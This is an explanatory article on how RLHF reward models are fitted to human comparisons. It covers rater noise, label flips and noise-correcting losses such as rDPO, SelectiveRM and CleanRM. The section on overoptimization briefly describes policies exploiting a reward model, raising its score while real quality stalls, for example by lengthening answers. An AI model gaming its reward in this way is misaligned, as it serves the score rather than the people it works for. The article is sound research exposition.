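# How reward models overfit to their human raters, and whether gaze, response time and other implicit signals help

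## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model learns from human judgments to give an answer a single score for quality. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots. Nobody can write a formula that defines a good answer to every question, so developers ask people, called raters, which of two answers is better and fit the reward model to their choices. They then train a second model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. The policy is the model that users talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

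Learning from comparisons is appealing because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. But a reward model can only learn what raters chose, and people choose for many reasons, some of which have little to do with quality.

The statistics go back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied them to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) then applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

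### Collecting the comparisons

The InstructGPT sequence is still a good guide to how a reward model is learned. It starts with a pretrained language model, which can continue any text but hasn't been trained specifically to answer people. Raters write sample answers, and the developers train the model on them until it answers passably. The tuned model then generates the answers that raters compare. It generates words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

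A rater reads the prompt and several answers, then ranks the answers. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield six and nine yield thirty-six. Other projects show two answers side by side and ask the rater to mark a preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his book, almost everyone then discards how strong the preference was and keeps only which answer was preferred. The reward model receives a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, but not how sure the rater was or how long the choice took.

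The "chosen" answer in a comparison is the one the rater judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train, or from a closely related one, because different language models produce different kinds of answers, and a reward model is more reliable on the kinds that occur in its training data.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

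Developers usually build the reward model from the tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes reward models that write out a verdict in words, but the single score is the classic form and fits the statistics of comparisons most directly.

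The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that links scores to choices. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is just a name for the S-shaped curve on the right. With equal scores the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73%. A gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

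Training means adjusting the network until its scores predict the choices that raters made. The measure of failure, the loss, for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model currently scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If a hundred raters judge this pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. A larger gap would increase the loss on the 27 raters who chose B by more than it reduced the loss on the other 73.

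So disagreement keeps the gap finite. When a pair has only one label, the loss on that label keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and below 0.01 at 5, and only other pairs with similar answers limit the gap. If the label was a mistake, training still pushes the model to fit it. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

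The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can only determine differences. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount to the scores, even a different amount for each prompt, changes none of the predicted choices. We therefore can't judge whether a poem is better than a piece of code from a score of 4 for the poem and 2 for the code. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the answers written by raters averaged zero.

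The unit of the score also depends on how consistent the raters are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the reward gap in the formula by an explicit noise scale, which is larger when raters are less consistent. Doubling all the true rewards and the noise scale together leaves every probability unchanged. A fitted gap of 1 could therefore come from a small difference in quality judged by careful raters or a large difference judged by careless ones, and the choices on a single pair cannot show which. This hardly matters if all raters are equally careless, but it does matter if some raters or kinds of prompt are noisier than others.

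### Training the policy

The policy starts as a copy of the tuned language model. It produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers do not simply maximise the score. They maximise

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

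The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those that raters compared. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which developers generate n answers without changing the policy and keep the one with the highest score.

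*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy. A reward model can predict most comparisons correctly and still be badly wrong about unusual answers. Policy training tends to magnify such errors because it moves the policy towards whatever scores well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method that trains the policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues got there by solving the penalised objective exactly. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the score becomes a function of the policy:

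$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here π is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. The remaining difference goes directly into the Bradley–Terry loss, and training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. However, DPO uses the same comparisons and the same formula, so mistaken labels harm it too.

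### The four parts of a label

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is twice as long, uses bulleted steps, and recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. Why would a rater pick B?

One can write the difference that the rater perceives between A and B as a sum:

$$d = q + b + u + e$$

The rater picks A when d is positive and B when it is negative. The first term, q, is the difference in the quality one wants to measure. The second, b, is shared bias, the tendency of most raters to favour something other than quality, such as length. Rater idiosyncrasy, u, is a stable taste or habit particular to one rater. Momentary noise, e, is error that would differ if the same rater judged the same pair again.

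| Part | In the wine example | The same rater judges again | More raters judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | A works and B ruins the jumper | Stays | Stays |
| Shared bias (b) | Longer answers look more thorough | Stays | Stays |
| Rater idiosyncrasy (u) | This rater loves bulleted steps | Stays | Shrinks |
| Momentary noise (e) | The rater skimmed B and missed the hot water | Shrinks | Shrinks |

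If the momentary noise follows the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped distribution whose cumulative curve is σ, then the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of q + b + u gives the exact chance that this rater picks A. The formula treats only the momentary noise as random and includes the other three parts in the score.

How fast the errors shrink is a question that people who study exam marking have worked on for a long time, under the name of generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for instance, splits essay marks into contributions from the writer, the task, the rater, their combinations and a remainder. The rule for averages, which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out for a different kind of rating, is to divide each error component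 by the number of conditions one averages over. For n raters who each judge a pair k times, that gives

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{nk}$$

If idiosyncrasy has a variance of 1 and momentary noise a variance of 4 (both invented values), one judgment by one rater has an error variance of 5. Averaging ten judgments by the same rater reduces it to 1.4, and no number of repeats will reduce it below 1. Averaging one judgment from each of ten raters reduces it to 0.5. The rule is exact for marks on a scale but only a rough guide for either-or choices. The formula does not include shared bias. If every rater favours longer answers, averaging produces a very precise estimate of q + b, and the comparisons can't be used to tell how much of it is b.

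A rater seldom judges the same pair twice, and a single judgment can't separate the rater's idiosyncrasy on that pair from momentary noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, an inconsistency that only repeated ratings could reveal. Without repeats, a reward model averages across similar pairs, and random errors on different pairs tend to cancel. A consistent taste, such as a liking for bulleted steps, recurs across pairs, so another thousand labels from the same rater will reduce the noise and make the taste easier to learn.

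The same cause of error can also belong to different parts. Mistakes from tiredness count as momentary noise if the tiredness occurs at random. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a whole team works under the same stressful conditions, and the strain pushes everyone's choices in one direction, averaging would not remove the effect, which makes it a shared bias. The logic seems right, but the paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurement of how often this happens.

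What counts as quality, q, depends on what the reward model is for. One person's love of bulleted steps is part of q in a model of what that person wants, but an error in a reward model for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

A reward model overfits when it learns features of its training data that do not hold for new raters, prompts or answers. The InstructGPT developers ran into a simple case. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model was trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass through the data. To prevent this, they processed all comparisons from each prompt together.

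The usual check for overfitting is to keep some data out of training and see whether the model is less accurate on it. If the held-out data consists of new pairs judged by the same raters, the check will detect a model that has memorised particular answers. Detecting a model that fits those raters' tastes too closely requires testing it on judgments from people who contributed none of the training data.

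Overoptimization happens when developers train a policy on the reward model until the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Ouyang and colleagues gave it as their reason for adding the KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later set out to measure it and described it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which scores on the same task diverge between datasets, whereas an overoptimized policy really has improved at getting a high score, but the score has stopped tracking what people wanted.

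Gao and colleagues give a toy model of the mildest form of overoptimization, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. Quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. Quality would fall only under worse conditions, such as noise with more extreme values or an error that grows as the policy moves away from familiar answers.

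Overfitting can cause overoptimization, but overoptimization can also happen without overfitting. For example, a reward model may correctly learn that raters favour longer answers. If new raters favour them too, the model will pass every held-out test, but a policy trained on it may still make its answers much longer than is useful.

### Explicit judgments and implicit signals

Rankings, ratings and thumbs-up clicks are explicit judgments, which raters give to assess an answer. An implicit signal is anything recorded from a person that they did not give as a judgment. The main candidates are response time, gaze, mouse movement, facial expression, tone of voice, brain activity, and what users do with an answer, such as copying it, editing it or writing a follow-up.

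Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, define implicit feedback slightly differently, including spoken and written comments, but their account of how it differs technically from explicit feedback still applies. A click on "A is better" can go into the training data unchanged, but somebody has to build a statistical model to translate a frown or a long look at the second paragraph into a value for the answer, and this extra step can introduce further errors.

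Some implicit signals may describe the rater rather than the answer. Metz and colleagues treat thinking time this way, for example as information about how much the rater knows. Such a signal helps determine how much weight to give the rater's explicit choice, but isn't counted as a preference itself.

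## Unreliable labels and the training losses that correct for them

Asking the same people to repeat a comparison is the obvious way to measure momentary noise, but developers seldom do it because a repeat costs as much as a new comparison and covers no new prompt. The few repeats available suggest that a sizeable minority of labels would be different on another day. Several groups have therefore changed the training loss to reduce the influence of labels that are probably wrong. This works well for random errors but badly for errors that are mostly in the same direction.

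### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs in total again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). This included 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better" and 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

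If a rater has a favourite in every pair and picks it with a probability of 0.8 each time, two choices on the same pair agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We would therefore expect 68% agreement if about one choice in five went against the rater's own preference. The same calculation puts that share at about 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better".

These figures are rough. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the scale also offered, and with so few judgments the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. But the difference is in the direction one would expect, and most developers discard information about how strong a preference is.

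Retests also show the highest accuracy a reward model can score against its raters' labels. If raters go against their own preferences in a fifth of their choices, a model that predicted every preference correctly would match only 80% of their labels. The memory study kept only the strong preferences for its own model, which predicted 72.8% of them. By the calculation above, the maximum would be about 85%.

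### Repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in two datasets that others had collected. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then paired similar prompts rated by the same person, requiring a cosine similarity between embeddings of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms (the maximum is 1). They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

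Both percentages probably overstate momentary noise, because the pairs are matched by prompt, and in PRISM the same prompt can receive answers of different quality. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had identical prompts and identical answers, and in 44 of those the same language model had written both answers. An appendix reports a much higher rate, about 55%, for a wider pool of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, and different answers to the same prompt may explain part of that too.

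The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a rater could sensibly score them 15 points apart. According to the counts in their appendix, raters placed the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, and these seem to be among the 240 "inconsistent" ones.

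A stricter count in the same paper is more convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues found 78 ratings out of 673 (11.6%) that are hard to defend. In 47 of them, one person gave scores more than 30 points apart to two prompts that made the same request in different words. In the other 31, the person scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to run a nuclear reactor past its safety systems.

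### Whether there was a preference to measure

The paper's larger claim, which draws on survey research, is that some labels don't record a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no settled opinion and were answering to be cooperative. Psychologists later argued that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

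Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases with identical prompts and answers into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Ask a better question |
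| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | Use for training |

The researchers assigned the types by judgment, asking, for instance, whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but this is almost true by definition, because generic content was one of the grounds for that classification. Since all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, they can't be used to estimate how common each type is among labels in general.

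Inattention alone doesn't explain these raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention could still explain many of the inconsistent ratings of greetings. For a reward model, it hardly matters whether someone scored a greeting at random out of boredom or for lack of an opinion, because both produce momentary noise.

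A better objection is that statisticians already have tools for this, such as extra parameters for unreliable raters and ambiguous items. The reply is that the four types need different treatment, and that a single noise term can't distinguish a label with no information from one that depends on how the question was worded. This seems half right, because a noise term that varies by item can't fix a badly worded question, but it can give a greeting zero weight, which is all that a non-attitude requires.

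The paper argues that some labeling errors are systematic, so they don't average out over many labels. The average harm score for the reactor prompt was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. The wording shifted the group as a whole, so more raters would only measure the shift more precisely. Errors did cancel for the two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, which averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart, close to the 24% for the reactor prompts.

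Repeating items adds little to a project's cost. In the paper's example of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With five raters, each would repeat 100 items, and the paper recommends at least 15 to 20. However, repeats don't detect stable disagreement between raters. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass, because each rates consistently.

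Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets or how much they harm the final model. Their own survey had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to equivalent items.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms shifted the average verdict, which should have stayed about the same if those raters differed from the others only by being noisier. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They took a low ratio as a sign of consistency, because it means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

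Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it. Removing the high-ratio raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological information about the raters explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used it to screen these people out in advance.

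The ratio is a questionable measure, though. A rater who distinguishes mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will have more variation within that theme than a rater who scores them all at 95. So "inconsistent" raters may include some of the most discerning ones, and the 13-point difference may arise partly because strict raters judge by topic.

The 18.6% is also hard to check. An appendix describes a simulation with random panels of five raters, in which the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels contained only low-ratio raters and for 11 when they contained only high-ratio raters. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered data, so, as they acknowledge, it is not yet known whether filtering helps.

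### Noise estimates for common datasets

Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so researchers have to estimate noise indirectly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other examples, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

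| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last column overstates the share of wrong labels. If 48% of SHP's either-or labels were wrong, the dataset would be almost worthless, yet developers have trained useful reward models on it. A likelier explanation for the high figures is that HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, whereas Pan and colleagues work with labels for single answers. An answer can lose a comparison because the alternative was slightly better, and a classifier given only one answer cannot predict that.

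The low figures can understate the number of wrong labels, because Cleanlab flags labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the data. If raters consistently favour long answers, a classifier will learn to predict that preference, and Cleanlab won't flag the resulting mistakes.

### What random flips do to the score

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for some noise, but only on close pairs. With a gap of 5 between the scores, it predicts that fewer than one rater in a hundred will pick the worse answer. But real raters misread, click the wrong button or stop caring however large the gap is. The simplest model of such errors gives each label a fixed chance ε of being flipped, so that it records the opposite of what the rater would otherwise have chosen.

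Let p be the probability that a rater prefers A when there are no flips. A label says "A" either because the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, or because the rater preferred B and a flip did occur:

$$P(\text{label says A}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A reward model fitted to these labels will score the two answers 1.05 apart instead of 2.20. With enough labels, the better answer still gets the higher score as long as ε is below 0.5, because the observed probability is then above one half whenever p is.

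Larger gaps shrink proportionally more. A true 60% becomes 56%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24, or by about 40%. A true 99% becomes 79%, and the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, or by about 70%. At most 80% of labels can favour an answer, however much better it is, so the gap can't exceed 1.39. The reward model therefore loses much of the distinction between a good answer's lead over a mediocre answer and its lead over a terrible one.

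Smaller score gaps also affect the policy. Policy training depends only on the ratio of the score to the penalty strength β, so halving all gaps has the same effect as doubling β, and a developer could lower β to compensate. But no single value of β will compensate when large gaps have shrunk more than small ones. Flips also increase the number of labels needed to tell which answer in a close pair is better, by a factor of 1/(1−2ε)², which is about 2.8 when the flip rate ε is 20%.

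### When errors depend on the pair

Label flips are more likely on some pairs than on others, since two long answers about tax law, for example, are harder to judge than two jokes. This variation can change the order of the scores even when the majority is right on every pair.

Suppose raters compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, but never with each other. Without flips, 90% would prefer A to C and 70% would prefer B to C, so A is the best of the three. Now suppose A is long and technical, which raises the flip rate on its comparisons to 40%, while the flip rate for B is 5%. A then wins 58% of its labelled comparisons with C, and B wins 68%. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A 0.32 above C and B 0.75 above C, so it ranks B above A.

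Errors can also be more likely in one direction. Suppose 70% of raters would pick the short, correct answer about red wine on wool from the previous section if they read both answers attentively. Of these raters, 40% are swayed by the length of the other answer and label it as better, while only 5% of those who would prefer the long answer make the opposite mistake. The short answer then gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5% of the labels. Fewer than 30% of the labels are flipped, but the majority now favors the long answer, and collecting more labels with the same error rates won't correct this.

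### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate ε is the same everywhere and we know it, we can undo its effect, for example by replacing p with ε + (1−2ε)p in the loss. When 20% of all labels are flipped and 74% of labels are A, the loss is then lowest at p = 0.9, which corresponds to the original gap of 2.20. Christiano and colleagues used this correction, assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Since a random answer is wrong half the time, their ε is 5%.

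Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare two other losses of this kind, both for DPO. One of them, rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the loss itself. If ℓ is the ordinary loss for the label we have and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, suppose the rater prefers A and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.11 for a label of A and 2.30 for a label of B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. We see the label A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03 = 0.11, the same as the loss with clean labels.

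However, the correction holds only on average, and it makes each label more extreme. For a pair with a single label, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. Ordinary training pushes less and less once the model agrees with the label, but the corrected loss always pushes with a strength of at least ε/(1−2ε), or 0.33 in this case. This makes a reward model that can memorise labels more likely to do so.

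The other loss, cDPO, which Mitchell described in 2023, is more conservative. It treats each label as having an 80% chance of being correct, so training stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once the predicted probability reaches 80%. This prevents extreme gaps but doesn't recover the true ones. If 74% of labels favor A, cDPO's prediction settles at about 64%, which is even further from the true 90%.

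The correction depends on knowing ε. If the true rate is 20% and we assume 10%, we correct the observed 74% to 80% instead of 90%. If the true rate is 10% and we assume 20%, 82% of the observed labels favor A. That is above the 80% maximum possible under our assumption, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues replace the fixed ε with one that depends on the pair. Their loss for a label is

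$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where p is the model's probability for the answer that the label favours and ε_x is the flip rate for that pair. A logistic regression estimates ε_x from six features. These are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them, and the same two quantities for how probable the language model finds each answer and for the score it implicitly gives each one.

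The new loss reduces how hard an unreliable label pushes the model. Suppose the flip rate ε_x is 0.2 and the model gives the labelled answer a probability of only 0.1, so the label contradicts a confident prediction. The label would push with a strength of 0.9 in ordinary DPO, but only 0.21 in the new loss. At a flip rate of 0.5 the push is zero, so the pair drops out of training. Above 0.5 the label pushes the model toward the other answer, as though someone had corrected it.

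The language model first trains briefly on the noisy labels, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. The researchers then alternate between fitting the flip rates with the language model fixed and training the language model with the flip rates fixed.

For the main test, they took UltraFeedback, removed the pairs with nearly equal scores, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. They then measured how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, gave the better answer the higher implicit score on test pairs with unaltered labels. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

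| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | rDPO | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

The improvement was very large and carried over to bigger models. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 78.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 62.1% to 78.5% for Mistral-7B. The rDPO column also shows that a uniform correction can do worse than guessing when flips aren't uniform, as it did at 40%.

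But the test suits the method. The researchers chose which labels to flip using a logistic model on the same kinds of features that their method uses, and flipped every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. The flips therefore followed a rule of the form that the method assumes. The researchers did make the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features. Still, accuracy was higher with 30% flips than with 10%, which would be strange if the errors resembled human carelessness. It makes sense if the method had estimated the rule and was using it to reverse the flips.

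A run without added flips is a better guide to real data. In that run, the new method's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO and 70.8% for the best rival. But when another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, the new method did no better than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 66.9% and 67.0%. A language model also produced the UltraFeedback labels, so even this run doesn't test the method on human errors.

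Noisy labels alone also can't determine the flip rate, because different combinations of preferences and flip rates can produce the same labels. If 74% of labels on some kind of pair favour A, it could be that 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, that 74% prefer A and none are flipped, or that everybody prefers A and 26% are flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimated flip rates converge to the right values, but only by assuming that the model's preference probabilities are already correct.

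### Leaving out labels that disagree with similar ones

SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport method of Pan and colleagues, leaves out the labels that fit worst with the labels of similar answers, rather than estimating a flip rate for each item. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. The standard example is moving a pile of sand to fill a set of holes.

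Here each answer has a label, good or bad, and the reward model predicts its score. A fixed language model turns every answer, together with its prompt, into an embedding. The method then matches labels with predictions. The penalty for matching the label of one answer with the prediction for another is the squared distance between the two answers' embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction. The penalty is small if the answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

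Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the labels, so those that are hardest to match are left out and don't affect that training step. If one answer is labeled "bad" but the model predicts high scores for all similar answers, its label will probably be left out. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

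They tested this on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted the ratings into binary labels, flipped 20% of the training labels at random, and trained a small network on top of fixed embeddings. The mean squared error on clean test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of the 15 other noise-correction methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so existing methods could already provide most of the gain. Leaving labels out helped most. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that had to match every label reached only 0.072.

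They also trained policies on the resulting reward models and had another language model judge whether the policies' answers were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a second set of prompts designed to elicit toxic content.

Pan and colleagues present the method as a way to handle noise that varies from item to item, but their main test flipped labels at a uniform rate. In an appendix they varied the rate between 5% and 20% and also made it different for good and bad answers, with similar results. The rate never depended on the content of the answer in these tests. Uniform flips are the easiest kind of noise for this method, because a randomly flipped label usually has correct labels around it. If raters make the same mistake on a whole group of similar answers, the wrong labels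 are consistent with each other and easy to fit.

### Calibrating with a small clean set

One way to tell flips from preferences is to collect some trusted labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by partly the same group, assumes that a developer has a few such labels, from an expert audit or repeated annotation, alongside a much larger noisy set.

CleanRM estimates two flip rates for each answer. One, μ, is the chance that a good answer receives the label "bad", and the other, ν, is the chance that a bad answer receives the label "good". From these it calculates a recovered label. With r = 1 for a label of "good" and 0 for "bad", the formula is

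$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.05, a label of "good" becomes 1.73 and a label of "bad" becomes −0.09. Neither value makes sense for a single answer, but the average is correct. A truly good answer gets the label "good" 60% of the time, so its average corrected label is 0.6 × 1.73 + 0.4 × (−0.09) ≈ 1.

CleanRM then uses optimal transport to measure how far the recovered labels are from the clean ones. The transport cost again combines the distance between embeddings with the disagreement between labels, so CleanRM compares noisy labels on medical answers, for example, mostly with clean labels on medical answers. It adjusts the estimates of μ and ν until the two sets of labels match as closely as possible. In a second stage, it trains the reward model with rDPO's corrected loss, using separate rates for the two kinds of error.

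Pan and colleagues prove that this loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are correct. They report that CleanRM predicted preferences better than other noise-correction methods and improved the policies trained on it. How well CleanRM would work elsewhere depends on the clean set. If that set contains no medical answers, it can't constrain the estimated flip rates for them.

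### Why a corrected loss keeps the bias

Suppose the short answer about wool is better by 0.5, but raters' general preference for length adds 1 to the long answer's score. Raters then perceive the long answer as better by 0.5, and 38% of them choose the short one. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, that share rises to 43%. A loss that corrects perfectly for the flips brings it back to 38%, and the long answer's lead in the fitted reward grows from 0.30 to 0.50. The correction removes the effect of the random flips but not the length bias, so the reward model favours the worse answer more strongly than it would without the correction.

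A correction for random flips can only recover the choices raters would have made without slips, and those choices still reflect their preference for length. The labels would look the same if the long answer really were better by 0.5, so no training loss can use them to distinguish a preference for length from a real difference in quality.

Flip rates that vary by pair don't correct a bias toward longer answers, because Xu and colleagues use the size of the length difference and not its sign. Their method can detect that labels are unreliable when one answer is much longer than the other, but it can't represent that the errors favour the longer one. SelectiveRM could make the bias worse. If most raters favour length, the labels from the few who chose the shorter answer disagree with those of similar answers, so SelectiveRM leaves them out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption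 may fail when noise resembles the systematic patterns of clean data.

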